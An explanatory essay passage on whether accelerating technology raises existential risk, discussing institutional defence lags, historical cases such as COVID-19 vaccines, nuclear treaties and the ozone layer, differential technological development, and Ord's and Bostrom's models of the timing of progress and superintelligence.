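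Faster discovery raises total risk if the same regulators, diplomats and laboratories have to deal with every invention and can handle only one at a time. Suppose that at the normal pace they finish each defence just as the next invention arrives. At double pace, the second invention waits five years before they start on it, the third ten, and the tenth 45. The ten inventions are undefended for 10, 15, 20 and so on up to 55 years, a total of 325 invention-years. At the worst point, six are undefended at once and the hazard rate is 1.8% a year. Although the dangers arrive earlier, the last defence is still ready in year 100, as it would be at the normal pace.

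Institutions can prevent this without doubling their speed. If they cut the time per invention from ten years to 5.9, X stays at 0.30, and any further improvement makes the faster pace safer than the normal one. A second team would also bring X back to 0.30.

Even a brief acceleration can do lasting damage if institutions have no spare capacity. Suppose institutions need ten years per invention, the second invention arrives five years early, and the rest follow at the usual ten-year intervals. Every invention after the first waits five years before institutions start on it, and X rises from 0.30 to 0.435. If institutions needed only eight years per invention, they would clear the backlog before the fourth arrived, and X would rise only from 0.24 to 0.252.

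Faster invention can also shorten the warning people get. Suppose separate teams each need ten years to build a defence, and start work when they see an invention coming, five years ahead. The invention is then undefended for five years. If the pace of invention doubles, the warning shrinks to two and a half years, the undefended period grows to seven and a half, and X rises from 0.15 to 0.225, even without a queue.

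### How long four protections took

History shows which lags people have shortened. The four protections in the table address dangers of very different scale, and only nuclear weapons could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe, but all four show how long institutional and natural processes can take.

| Danger | Starting date | First broad protection | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Genetic sequence published, January 2020 | First vaccine authorised by a stringent regulator, December 2020 | 326 days |
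| Spread of nuclear weapons | First test, July 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, March 1970 | Nearly 25 years |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Scientific warning, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol in force, January 1989 | 14 and a half years |
| High-risk uses of AI | EU law proposed, April 2021 | Main duties due to apply, December 2027 | 6 and a half years |

#### Vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that a defence lag can shrink. *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), by CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, compares them with four earlier vaccines and finds that developers worked five to ten times as fast. The final stage of clinical trials took about four months instead of 26 to 48, and regulators reviewed the vaccines in less than a month instead of a year. Developers also cut the idle time between steps, such as waiting for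 a committee to meet, from about 12 months to less than three weeks.

Most of these savings came from money and organisation. Governments paid companies to build factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies ran stages side by side that are normally run in sequence. Designing the vaccine was already quick. Moderna produced its first batches 42 days after the sequence came out and received American authorisation on day 342. Even if faster science had made the design instantaneous, 300 days of testing, manufacturing and review would have remained.

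(Those 42 days depended on years of earlier work on related coronaviruses and on mRNA technology. The American government had committed up to $125 million in 2016 to Moderna's work on vaccines for the Zika virus.)

Some stages of vaccine development depend on biology. A full immune response takes 14 to 21 days to appear. To show that a vaccine prevents disease, researchers have to wait until enough people in the unvaccinated group fall ill. AstraZeneca ran trials of its COVID-19 vaccine in Brazil and South Africa because too few people in the northern hemisphere were catching the virus at the time. CEPI estimates that combining the best practices from COVID-19 would shorten development to 250 to 300 days if regulators still waited for this evidence.

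The G7 and other governments have endorsed a more ambitious goal, the 100 Days Mission. In CEPI's plan, developers would spend about five weeks adapting a prototype vaccine for a related virus and eight weeks testing the result. Regulators would then take about a week to authorise it for the people at highest risk, based on evidence of an immune response, before a trial had shown that the vaccine prevents disease. The plan therefore gets much of its speed by moving slow stages to before the outbreak or after the first authorisation. CEPI acknowledges that this brings safety risks and would be justified only in a severe emergency. Russia, China and India set some precedent by authorising COVID-19 vaccines on similar evidence, without evident harm as far as CEPI can tell.

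Gaining a few months can be very valuable against a disease that spreads exponentially. CEPI's *What will it take?* points out that a vaccine ready within 100 days would have arrived in April 2020, after about two million recorded cases, instead of in December, after almost 70 million. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because vaccinating people takes time after a vaccine is authorised.

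By 2026 the science had advanced, but the organisation around it was weakening. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Several large donors cut their funding in 2025, and the United States closed programmes for new vaccines and antiviral drugs. The Secretariat expects AI to shorten development times considerably, but its chair, Mona Nemer, writes in the report's foreword that the greatest concern is a widening gap between what science can do and what politics and finance allow. Faster discovery would probably widen that gap unless funding recovered.

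#### Treaties

The nuclear lag was almost entirely political. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. By the end of 1964 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons. The two superpowers put forward rival drafts of a non-proliferation treaty in 1965, agreed on a common text in 1967 and opened the treaty for signature in July 1968. It took effect in March 1970, once enough countries had ratified it. Drafting and ratification took less than five years of the 25-year lag, and for most of the other 20 the main powers did not want the same treaty.

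Those powers could move very fast when they agreed. In July 1963, after years of stalled talks and nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators took ten days to settle a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. It was in force by October. Better technology could have helped a little, for instance by making cheating easier to detect, but it could not have made rivals trust each other twice as fast.

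The Non-Proliferation Treaty also shows that a treaty can enter into force without ending the danger it addresses. It probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested them since then, and the largest arsenals still exist. If the defence lag is counted until the danger ends, it has lasted more than 80 years so far.

Governments acted quickly once the ozone hole was discovered, but they could not make the atmosphere recover quickly. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high above the Earth. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. They tightened it within a few years, and rich countries stopped almost all production by 1996. But the main CFCs stay in the air for about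 50 to 100 years, and a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would recover only around 2066.

Faster science would have helped at the start, because nobody could act until chemists had worked out the danger, but it would not have made the gases break down sooner.

A slow natural process of this kind resembles the fixed lag in the queue example. Two gases can decay at the same time, and two patients can develop immune responses at the same time, without either delaying the other. Diplomats and regulators, however, have to divide their time between problems. A slow institution can therefore be more dangerous than an equally slow natural process when inventions arrive quickly, although the institution is easier to speed up.

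#### Laws

Technology can also change while lawmakers are writing the rules for it, as happened with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and negotiators then had to add rules for general-purpose models to a text organised around specific uses. The act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to apply two years later.

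The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for some systems. A major reason was that the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. More staff could have written the standards sooner, but companies would still have needed some time to test and document their systems, though probably not another 16 months.

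The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and the amendment became law about eight months later, whereas the original act took more than three years. A legislature can evidently act quickly on a narrow change that gives companies more time. Agreeing on new duties is harder, and lawmakers may have to restart parts of that work more often if the technology changes faster.

### A century in a decade

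In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years, to show what happens when technology speeds up but people do not. They point out that if every historical process sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. Speeding up technology alone is like slowing down everything else. On their figures, it is as if technology had kept its actual pace for the past century while every person was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

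In the compressed history, scientists test an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching the torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

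Under the same compression, the first nuclear test would have come in early 1927. If diplomats had still needed nearly 25 years to bring a non-proliferation treaty into force, they would have finished in the early 1950s, more than 15 years after the world had acquired every weapon of 2025.

Forethought thinks a speed-up of about this size is likely once AI systems can do the work of human researchers. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work AI systems can do has been growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI systems contribute as much as humans do, total research effort would begin to grow much faster too. In a summary of the paper, Forethought adds that this would happen even if AI systems did not improve their own software and developers stopped adding computing power.

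The estimate depends on how far thinking alone can speed up discovery. Forethought expects the largest gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology. It expects smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, and gives drug development as an example. This limits the acceleration, but it may also hold back some of the protections. If designing a pathogen on a computer becomes ten times as fast while testing a drug against it becomes only twice as fast, the defence lag shrinks by less than the time between new threats. (Making the pathogen would take laboratory work as well, so the difference could be smaller than the design stage suggests.)

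Institutions run on their own schedules. Politicians serve terms of several years, new officials need training, and legal procedures set minimum periods for notice and comment. Forethought's example is the American drug regulator, the FDA, which held its key advisory meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. A rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice before such a meeting may explain some of the delay, but at most about half. Because the notice period is a legal requirement, lawmakers can remove it in advance.

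### Whether institutions would keep up

One reply to Forethought is that institutions speed up when they have to, as they did with the COVID-19 vaccines and the 1963 test ban. Schedules that look fixed in ordinary times are often set by habit or cost. If so, the pace of institutions in quiet decades is a poor guide to their pace in a decade of extraordinary change.

In those two cases, however, people acted after something had frightened them. Negotiators settled the test ban after a crisis that might have led to nuclear war, and vaccine developers began to hurry once the disease was spreading. Such pressure helps when a danger gives a survivable warning, but not when the first event is a catastrophe that leaves nobody to respond. Pressure also fades, as the cuts to pandemic funding within five years of COVID-19 show, and it does not always produce quick agreement. Even with the memory of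 COVID-19 fresh, governments took nearly three years to negotiate the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement. They adopted it in May 2025, but in January 2026 they were still negotiating its annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them.

Institutions can also speed up one task by neglecting others. CEPI gives regulators some of the credit for the COVID-19 vaccines because they made the vaccines their staff's top priority. Regulators could not have given ten emergencies that priority at once. CEPI also warns that several developers may compete for the same trial sites and volunteers during a single outbreak. Public health may already have a mild backlog of emergencies. According to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, health systems faced mpox, Ebola, Marburg virus, chikungunya and bird flu in 2025, while budgets were shrinking.

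AI might help institutions directly. Forethought suggests that AI systems could advise policymakers, find deals that rival governments would both accept, and check that each side was keeping its promises without exposing its other secrets. If an AI negotiator's memory could be erased, governments could show it confidential information and receive only the proposed agreement. Verification might matter more than speed, because much of the lag in nuclear governance came from distrust. A reliable way to detect cheating could make some treaties acceptable years earlier.

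Help from AI has to arrive before the dangers, and officials have to use it. Forethought noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the most powerful public AI models. Leaders may also ignore good advice, or struggle to judge between conflicting advice from several systems. Forethought concludes that AI could help significantly, but that the speed of human thought and the schedules of institutions would still limit good decisions.

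It therefore recommends doing more of the work beforehand. Governments and companies could agree now on rules that take effect only if a specified danger appears, such as clear evidence that an AI system has acquired a hazardous ability. This resembles CEPI's library of prototype vaccines, since most of the slow work is finished before anyone needs the result. If the preparation is complete when the invention arrives, the response is not delayed and does not have to wait behind other problems. The method works only for dangers that people can describe in advance, and they may miss many. In Forethought's thought experiment, even a careful forecaster in 1925 would not have foreseen many of the main challenges of the following century.

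The queue example gives a rough idea of how much faster institutions would need to become. Suppose the ten inventions arrive one year apart instead of ten years apart, as in a century compressed into a decade. If institutions still handle one at a time and take ten years over each, X is 1.5 and the chance of survival is 22%. To keep X at 0.30, they would have to cut the time per invention to about 2.6 years, a little under four times as fast. If there were a hundred inventions instead of ten, they would have to cut it to one year, ten times as fast. Vaccine developers achieved a speed-up of about that size in 2020, for one disease and with the attention of nearly every government.

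## Which technologies arrive first

Slow institutions matter less if a protection is ready before the danger it guards against. People can influence which comes first by speeding up some technologies and slowing others. This selective acceleration can raise total risk even where uniform acceleration would lower it.

Suppose a weapon is due in year 50 and a defence against it in year 80. The risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year between those dates and zero the rest of the time.

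| What speeds up | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 50 | Year 80 | 30 | 5.8% |
| All research doubles in speed | Year 25 | Year 40 | 15 | 3.0% |
| Only weapons research doubles | Year 25 | Year 80 | 55 | 10.4% |
| Weapons research doubles, defence research goes 20% faster | Year 25 | Year 67 | 42 | 8.0% |
| Only defence research doubles | Year 50 | Year 40 | 0 | 0% |

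In the fourth row, both inventions arrive early, but the world is more dangerous because the weapon arrives 25 years sooner and the defence only 13 years sooner. If weapons research doubles in speed, defence research has to go only about 45% faster to keep the exposure at 30 years, and any further speedup in defence research makes the world safer.

A speed-up can unintentionally advance some technologies more than others. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, imagines a philanthropist whose grants make scientific institutions work better. The grants might help terrorists engineer viruses sooner without speeding up the AI companies whose work could provide a defence.

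### Deciding what to speed up

In 2002, Bostrom proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He called this "differential technological development". He thought bans were unreliable because someone will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, whatever other countries decide. A single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots, tiny machines that could copy themselves in the wild, could be fatal. But governments still have some influence over how soon technologies arrive and in what order. In biology, his proposal meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

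Bostrom considered a development neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country made it and gained a lead over its enemies. That is right if the weapon and the defence both arrive the same number of years early. But doubling the speed of both kinds of research, as in the second row of the table, halves the exposure.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, in *Superintelligence*, still calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, including those that protect against natural dangers as well as technological ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a method for governments and research funders. They look for cases where one technology reduces a specific risk from another, then ask whether anyone can change the relative timing of the two. Their precedent is low-emission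 energy, which governments promoted to limit climate change. They distinguish safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples of each in *Differential Technology Development*.

| Kind of technology | How it reduces the danger | Familiar example | Example from biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the dangerous technology itself | Carbon capture at a power plant | Weak points that researchers build into a modified pathogen |
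| Defensive | Protects people without changing the dangerous technology | Seat belts | A vaccine against a whole class of viruses |
| Substitute | Does the same job with less risk | Solar power in place of coal | Animal vaccines that do not rely on a self-spreading virus |

Solar power shows how much early support can achieve. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so after ten doublings a panel costs about a tenth as much. Climate change was slow enough to allow decades for this, but a new weapon might not leave as much time. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, uses the same method under a different name.

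Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, added a political requirement. He favours technologies that make defence easier relative to attack without giving more power to a central authority (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*). He wants tools that are safe even if the wrong people are in charge. He calls his position d/acc, for defensive accelerationism, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. He set out his view in November 2023 in the essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

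His examples cover physical, biological, digital and information defence. For pandemics, he recommends air filters, wastewater monitoring and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions. To counter misinformation, he recommends prediction markets and Community Notes, which lets social network users add context to misleading posts.

A requirement to avoid centralised control can reverse the judgement that a technology is worth promoting. In 2002 Bostrom favoured promoting surveillance because it would help governments enforce rules against dangerous technology. Buterin objects to centralised control even for safety, since those in control may cause the danger themselves or use their role as protectors to stay in power permanently. Surveillance might stop an engineered plague, but it might also help create an inescapable dystopia, which Ord counts as an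 existential catastrophe.

### When a dangerous technology protects against others

The order of two inventions can matter more than the date of either. Sandberg points out that vaccines could have been developed before people made long sea voyages. If they had been, he argues, they would have prevented the huge epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas, assuming the people who had the vaccines shared them. He also imagines a world that developed space rockets before nuclear weapons, and so had settlements beyond Earth by the time a nuclear war was possible. This example is less convincing, because the first nuclear powers would also have had rockets ready to carry their bombs.

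The choice is harder when the protective technology is itself dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom argued that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, should arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point. If it came first and turned out well, it could help design defences against nanobots quickly, which would shorten the time without protection. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, with one possible exception. It would make copying human brains into computers much easier, which might matter if that turned out to be the safer route to superintelligence.

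The main drawback of this plan, according to McAleese (2022) in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, is that hurrying superintelligence so that it comes first leaves developers less time to make it safe. The table shows the trade-off, using Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI this century and McAleese's total of about 8% for other new technologies, which is based on Ord's figures. It also uses McAleese's rough guess that each year of safety research lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point. It assumes that a well-behaved superintelligence would cut the risk from the other technologies to 1%, a figure invented for this example.

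| What happens | Risk from superintelligence | Risk from the other technologies | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other technologies come first | 10% | 8% | 83% |
| Developers hurry superintelligence by 4 years so that it comes first | 14% | 1% | 85% |
| Developers hurry it by 10 years so that it comes first | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| Governments delay the other technologies so that superintelligence comes first | 10% | 1% | 89% |

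With these figures, hurrying helps only if it takes six years or less to change the order. McAleese recommends delaying the other technologies instead, because that changes the order without using up preparation time. He acknowledges that this would take international coordination that may be hard to achieve.

McAleese also asks whether superintelligence should come sooner if nobody can delay anything else. He estimates that state risks, including nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters, add about 0.003% a year. That is about 1/300 of the gain he expects from a year of safety research, so these risks give little reason to hurry. He thinks the other new technologies could give a better reason, because their combined risk of 8% is close to that of AI. But spread evenly over a century, that is about 0.08% a year, still less than a tenth of the gain from a year's research. On his figures,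 hurrying makes sense only if much of the other danger is concentrated in a few years and superintelligence can arrive just before them.

The answer depends on his estimate of the gain from safety research, which is very uncertain. *Differential technological development*, an early forum post on the subject, describes a simple model based on survey results. In that model, faster AI progress could easily reduce humanity's exposure to the most extreme risks, but changing a few numbers that are very hard to estimate could reverse the result.

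Bostrom's later view that fast progress in computer hardware is undesirable is consistent with his 2002 argument, because someone can want superintelligence to come before nanotechnology without wanting either soon.

Changing the order in which technologies arrive can also add a dangerous transition. *Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's discussion of brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a human brain. Emulations might be safer than an AI built from scratch and might later help people control one, but humanity would then go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. If emulation carried a 6% risk and the later AI a 5% risk, the total would be 10.7%, slightly higher than a 10% risk from AI alone. Bostrom thinks emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but is unsure whether it would reduce the total risk.

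The same notes report an argument by Kenzi Amodei that dangers other than AI may be larger than Bostrom assumes. Nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations spreading through space, so something may usually stop them. A hostile AI is an unlikely explanation, because it would probably spread through space too and be just as visible. If most civilisations perish from something else before they build superintelligence, there is more reason to build it early. However, the obstacle could be a step far in our past, such as the origin of life. One reader replied that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet.

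### Whether people can choose the order

In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), which Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought military science could be kept secret for perhaps five years, and that any division between useful and harmful subjects would disappear within ten.

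Clancy replies that even a few years' delay could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. A temporary delay can reduce risk, as the earlier example of ten dangerous inventions shows. Each invention went undefended for ten years. If governments could delay every weapon by five years while work on the defences continued, the exposure would halve, and X would fall from 0.30 to 0.15. This works only if researchers can start on a defence before the weapon exists.

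Delaying a technology is hardest when it is cheap, easy to hide and in demand. Sandberg finds that no ban he examined was completely effective, but that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. In 1995, for example, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle. American export controls failed to stop the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code.

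Speeding up a defence requires much less agreement than preventing a dangerous technology, because a single funder can pay for a defence, while prevention requires every capable group to hold back. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous project is worth doing. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. If ten funders each have a 10% chance of seeing the value of a neglected defence, the chance that at least one funds it is also 65%. Sandberg therefore thinks speeding up protections deserves more attention than slowing down threats.

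Building defences may not be enough if the danger is close. Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that AI might match human abilities within three years and far exceed them three years later, which would leave too little time to build good defences. In that case, someone would also have to slow the dangerous work.

In reply, Buterin first proposes legal liability for harm caused by AI. He would consider holding the owners of hijacked equipment liable too, to give them a reason to secure it. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. For example, large AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week. This goes well beyond accelerating defence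 and depends on the kind of central control he otherwise distrusts, though he would limit it to industrial hardware and spread it across several bodies.

Dual-use technologies, which can both help and harm, remain a problem even when people have time, because experts often misjudge what an invention will do. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military use for Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers used it to build a stealth bomber.

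Sandberg replies that some effects are easier to predict. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary bombs because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Research that makes a virus spread more easily is also dangerous by design. Prediction is easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly enough for people to see its effects. It is much harder for general-purpose technologies and for those that act through a long chain of consequences.

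Deciding whether to speed up a technology is easier for finished protections than for basic research. An air filter removes viruses directly, and engineers can measure how well it works. Another example is encryption that quantum computers cannot break, which companies and governments are already developing because quantum computers may one day break nearly all the encryption in use today. But a better method for designing proteins could help both vaccine makers and people who want to build a pathogen, and it is hard to say in advance which side would gain more.

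In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that if advancing all progress would be harmful on the whole, but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts would probably be worse than advancing everything. Suppose that moving everything forward by a year lowers the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, while moving only the protective technologies forward raises it by 0.2 points. Moving everything else forward must then lower it by 0.3 points. Ord suggests that the best response might be to promote moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay science, technology and economic growth.

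His arithmetic works for small changes, but it does not show that most other research is harmful. A few fields could cause nearly all of the damage, with the rest having no effect. For large changes, the separate effects also do not sum to the combined effect. In the first table of this section, doubling the speed of weapons research alone adds 0.05 to X and doubling that of defence research alone removes 0.06, but doubling both removes 0.03 rather than the 0.01 that adding the two effects would give.

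Ord's reasoning also works in reverse. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that uniform acceleration lowers risk, but some parts of it are harmful, the other parts must be better than average. So if people can identify the harmful parts, choosing what to speed up is safer than speeding up everything, whether progress as a whole is good or bad.

### Protection from nature

One common argument for faster progress is that it protects people from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural plagues. This protection reduces the risk of human extinction very little if natural risk is below one in 870,000 a year, the upper limit from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019). They based this limit on how long the genus *Homo*, which includes modern humans and their closest extinct relatives, has survived, which is about two million years. At a constant risk of one in 870,000 a year, the chance of surviving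 that long would have been only 10%, and at a higher risk it would have been lower.

If the limit is right, ending all natural risk ten years early through faster discovery would lower X by less than 0.000012. Humanity faces that much risk in about four days if today's total hazard rate is 0.1% a year.

The true natural risk could be higher than the limit. Bostrom warned in 2002 that people can only observe a planet on which their ancestors survived, so a long record of survival may make the past look safer than it was. Records of other mammals help, because humans could have survived while many other species died out. They are little help with disasters that would sterilise the whole planet, since those would leave nobody to study any record. Even if the limit were ten times too low, the ten-year gain would equal only about six weeks of danger at 0.1% a year.

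Without protection, a natural disaster would eventually end humanity. But if the risk is one in 870,000 a year, delaying protection by a thousand years would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction. Humanity therefore has good reason to develop protection eventually, but almost no reason to accept extra danger to get it sooner.

The limit covers only extinction. Natural plagues have killed many millions of people without coming close to ending humanity, and medical progress prevents many such deaths. Smaller disasters could also contribute to a larger one. For instance, a volcanic eruption could ruin harvests, and the resulting famine could lead to a war between nuclear powers.

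## What a change of date is worth

If faster discovery leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged, as in Jones's roulette, it brings any catastrophe sooner, but it also brings better medicine and higher incomes sooner. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how the years gained compare with the years lost, and on whose years count.

### Skipping a year

In his 2024 Forethought essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord considers the value of permanently putting every kind of progress one year ahead. Since life has tended to get better, this seems to make every later year slightly better than it would have been. Ord objects that humanity will end at some point, and the usual argument for progress ignores whether advancing it would also change the end date.

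Faster progress doesn't change the date of humanity's end if an outside event sets it, such as the Sun burning out or an asteroid striking. But if people cause the end themselves, for example by inventing a weapon that soon kills everyone, faster progress brings it forward.

In this invented example, quality of life starts at 100, rises by 1 a year and ends after 50 years. The total is the average quality multiplied by the number of years.

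| Change | Years left | Quality of life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 to 150 | 6,250 |
| One-year advance, end date fixed | 50 | 101 to 151 | 6,300 |
| One-year advance, end comes a year earlier | 49 | 101 to 150 | 6,149.5 |
| Progress doubles in speed, end date fixed | 50 | 100 to 200 | 7,500 |
| Progress doubles in speed, end comes at the same level of progress | 25 | 100 to 150 | 3,125 |

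With a fixed end date, a one-year advance swaps a year at about 100 for one at about 150. If the end also comes a year earlier, people lose the year at about 100 and get nothing in exchange. They might not notice the loss for a long time, because for 49 years life is one point better than it would have been. Then they lose a final year worth about 150, which outweighs all those gains. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one good song fewer.

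Ord stresses that he is not arguing against progress. He does not say which kind of ending is more likely, but he shows how to account for the uncertainty. If the final years will be ten times as good as the present ones, a one-year advance is worthwhile if the chance that the end date is fixed is above 10%. In the example, where the final year is only 1.5 times as good, the chance would have to be above two-thirds.

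The moving end date corresponds roughly to transition risk. With state risk, the jump also skips a year of danger, so it is worthwhile if the hazard rate times the expected value of the whole future exceeds the value of the skipped year. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the future has to be worth more than about 1,000 years like the present one. If the hazard rate and the quality of life never changed, the future would be worth exactly that, and the jump would achieve nothing. The jump is therefore worthwhile only if the future will be better or safer than the present.

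### How impatience hides the loss

Ord thinks economists have overlooked the problem partly because their models often assume that progress goes on forever, so there is always another, better year to replace the one people skipped. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which the debt passes from one year to the next and never comes due.

Many models also include pure time preference, which gives less weight to wellbeing just because it comes later. In the example where the end comes sooner, a one-year advance loses 100.5 points if every year counts equally. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the loss shrinks to about 8 points, and at 5% the advance appears to gain about 6. People still lose a year of life, but at 5% the last year counts for only about 8% of what it would today. Ord describes an argument for progress that relies on this discounting as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

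### Objections to Ord's argument

In an online discussion of the essay, one reader pointed out that skipping a year is good if the year does more harm than good. Someone might believe that animal suffering on factory farms outweighs the value of human lives today, and that progress will eventually end factory farming. That person should want to skip the present. Ord agreed that this could be right but said it was very different from the usual case for progress.

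Another reader doubted that anything people do now will have much effect after a few centuries, since the benefits of health programmes, for instance, fade. Ord replied that if the world of the year 1000 had existed in 999, the technology of 2025 would presumably have arrived in 2024, because little about quality of life depends on the calendar. He did not expect most health programmes to have such a lasting effect, and thought it more likely from work at the frontier of knowledge than from efforts to help poorer countries catch up.

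Quality of life might also level off one day, and reaching that level a year earlier would then hardly matter. Ord answered that this is a different argument from his. It suggests that preventing catastrophe matters even more than progress, not that progress is as likely to do harm as good. The second conclusion requires considering that humanity's future will end and that faster progress might bring the end forward. He also thought an extra year could be worth a great deal to a civilisation spread over many worlds.

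Some defenders of progress argue that a society that stops advancing will start to decline. Ord finds this plausible, but the argument might justify faster growth when the economy is growing by 2% a year and not when it is already growing by 5%. Those who make it would also have to admit that progress may shorten humanity's future and argue that it is necessary anyway.

### Counting only people alive today

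Ord counts every year of humanity's future, whoever lives in it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Nearly all of these people will die within a century unless medicine improves greatly, and about 170,000 die every day. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

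He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence that worked as intended would find treatments for ageing, and everyone would then face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, an immediate launch gives people longer lives on average than never launching if

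$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40.$$

This is true for any x below about 97%. If the treatments added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Developers could also wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let $p_0$ be the chance of disaster if they launch today, and r the rate at which that chance shrinks. With $m_0$ for the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and $m_1$ for the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), the wait that gives people the longest life expectancy is

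$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}.$$

If the result is negative, they should launch at once. A year's delay gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Dying before it is a loss only if the launch would have gone well, so this risk matters less when the launch is very dangerous. The table applies the formula to several cases.

| Yearly fall in the chance of disaster | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Chance of disaster at launch, after any wait |
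|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years | 69% |
| 5% | None | 9 years | 18 years | 32% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

The longest waits are justified only when safety research moves at an intermediate speed and the initial danger is high. If the research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

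Bostrom chooses these waits to benefit people alive today, not to minimise existential risk. Suppose the chance of disaster starts at 50% and falls each year by 5% of its current level. The best wait is then about nine years, which leaves a 32% chance of disaster and gives people alive today an average of 774 more years. Waiting 60 years would reduce the chance of disaster to about 2%, but only 22% of today's population would live to see the launch, and average remaining life would fall to 336 years.

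Time preference has the opposite effect here from the one in Ord's example. With a discount rate of 3%, the best wait rises from nine years to 15, because most of the extra life lies centuries away while the danger is immediate. But if life after the launch is also better, impatient people want it to start soon. The best wait falls to about six years if life becomes twice as good and to about five months if it becomes ten times as good. Bostrom also allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and this reluctance makes the best waits somewhat longer.

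### Moving fast and then pausing

In a more detailed version of the model, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system ready to launch, since they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. He assumes very rapid gains for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to pause for some months or a few years once the system is ready. It can even be worth hurrying through the earlier years to reach that point.

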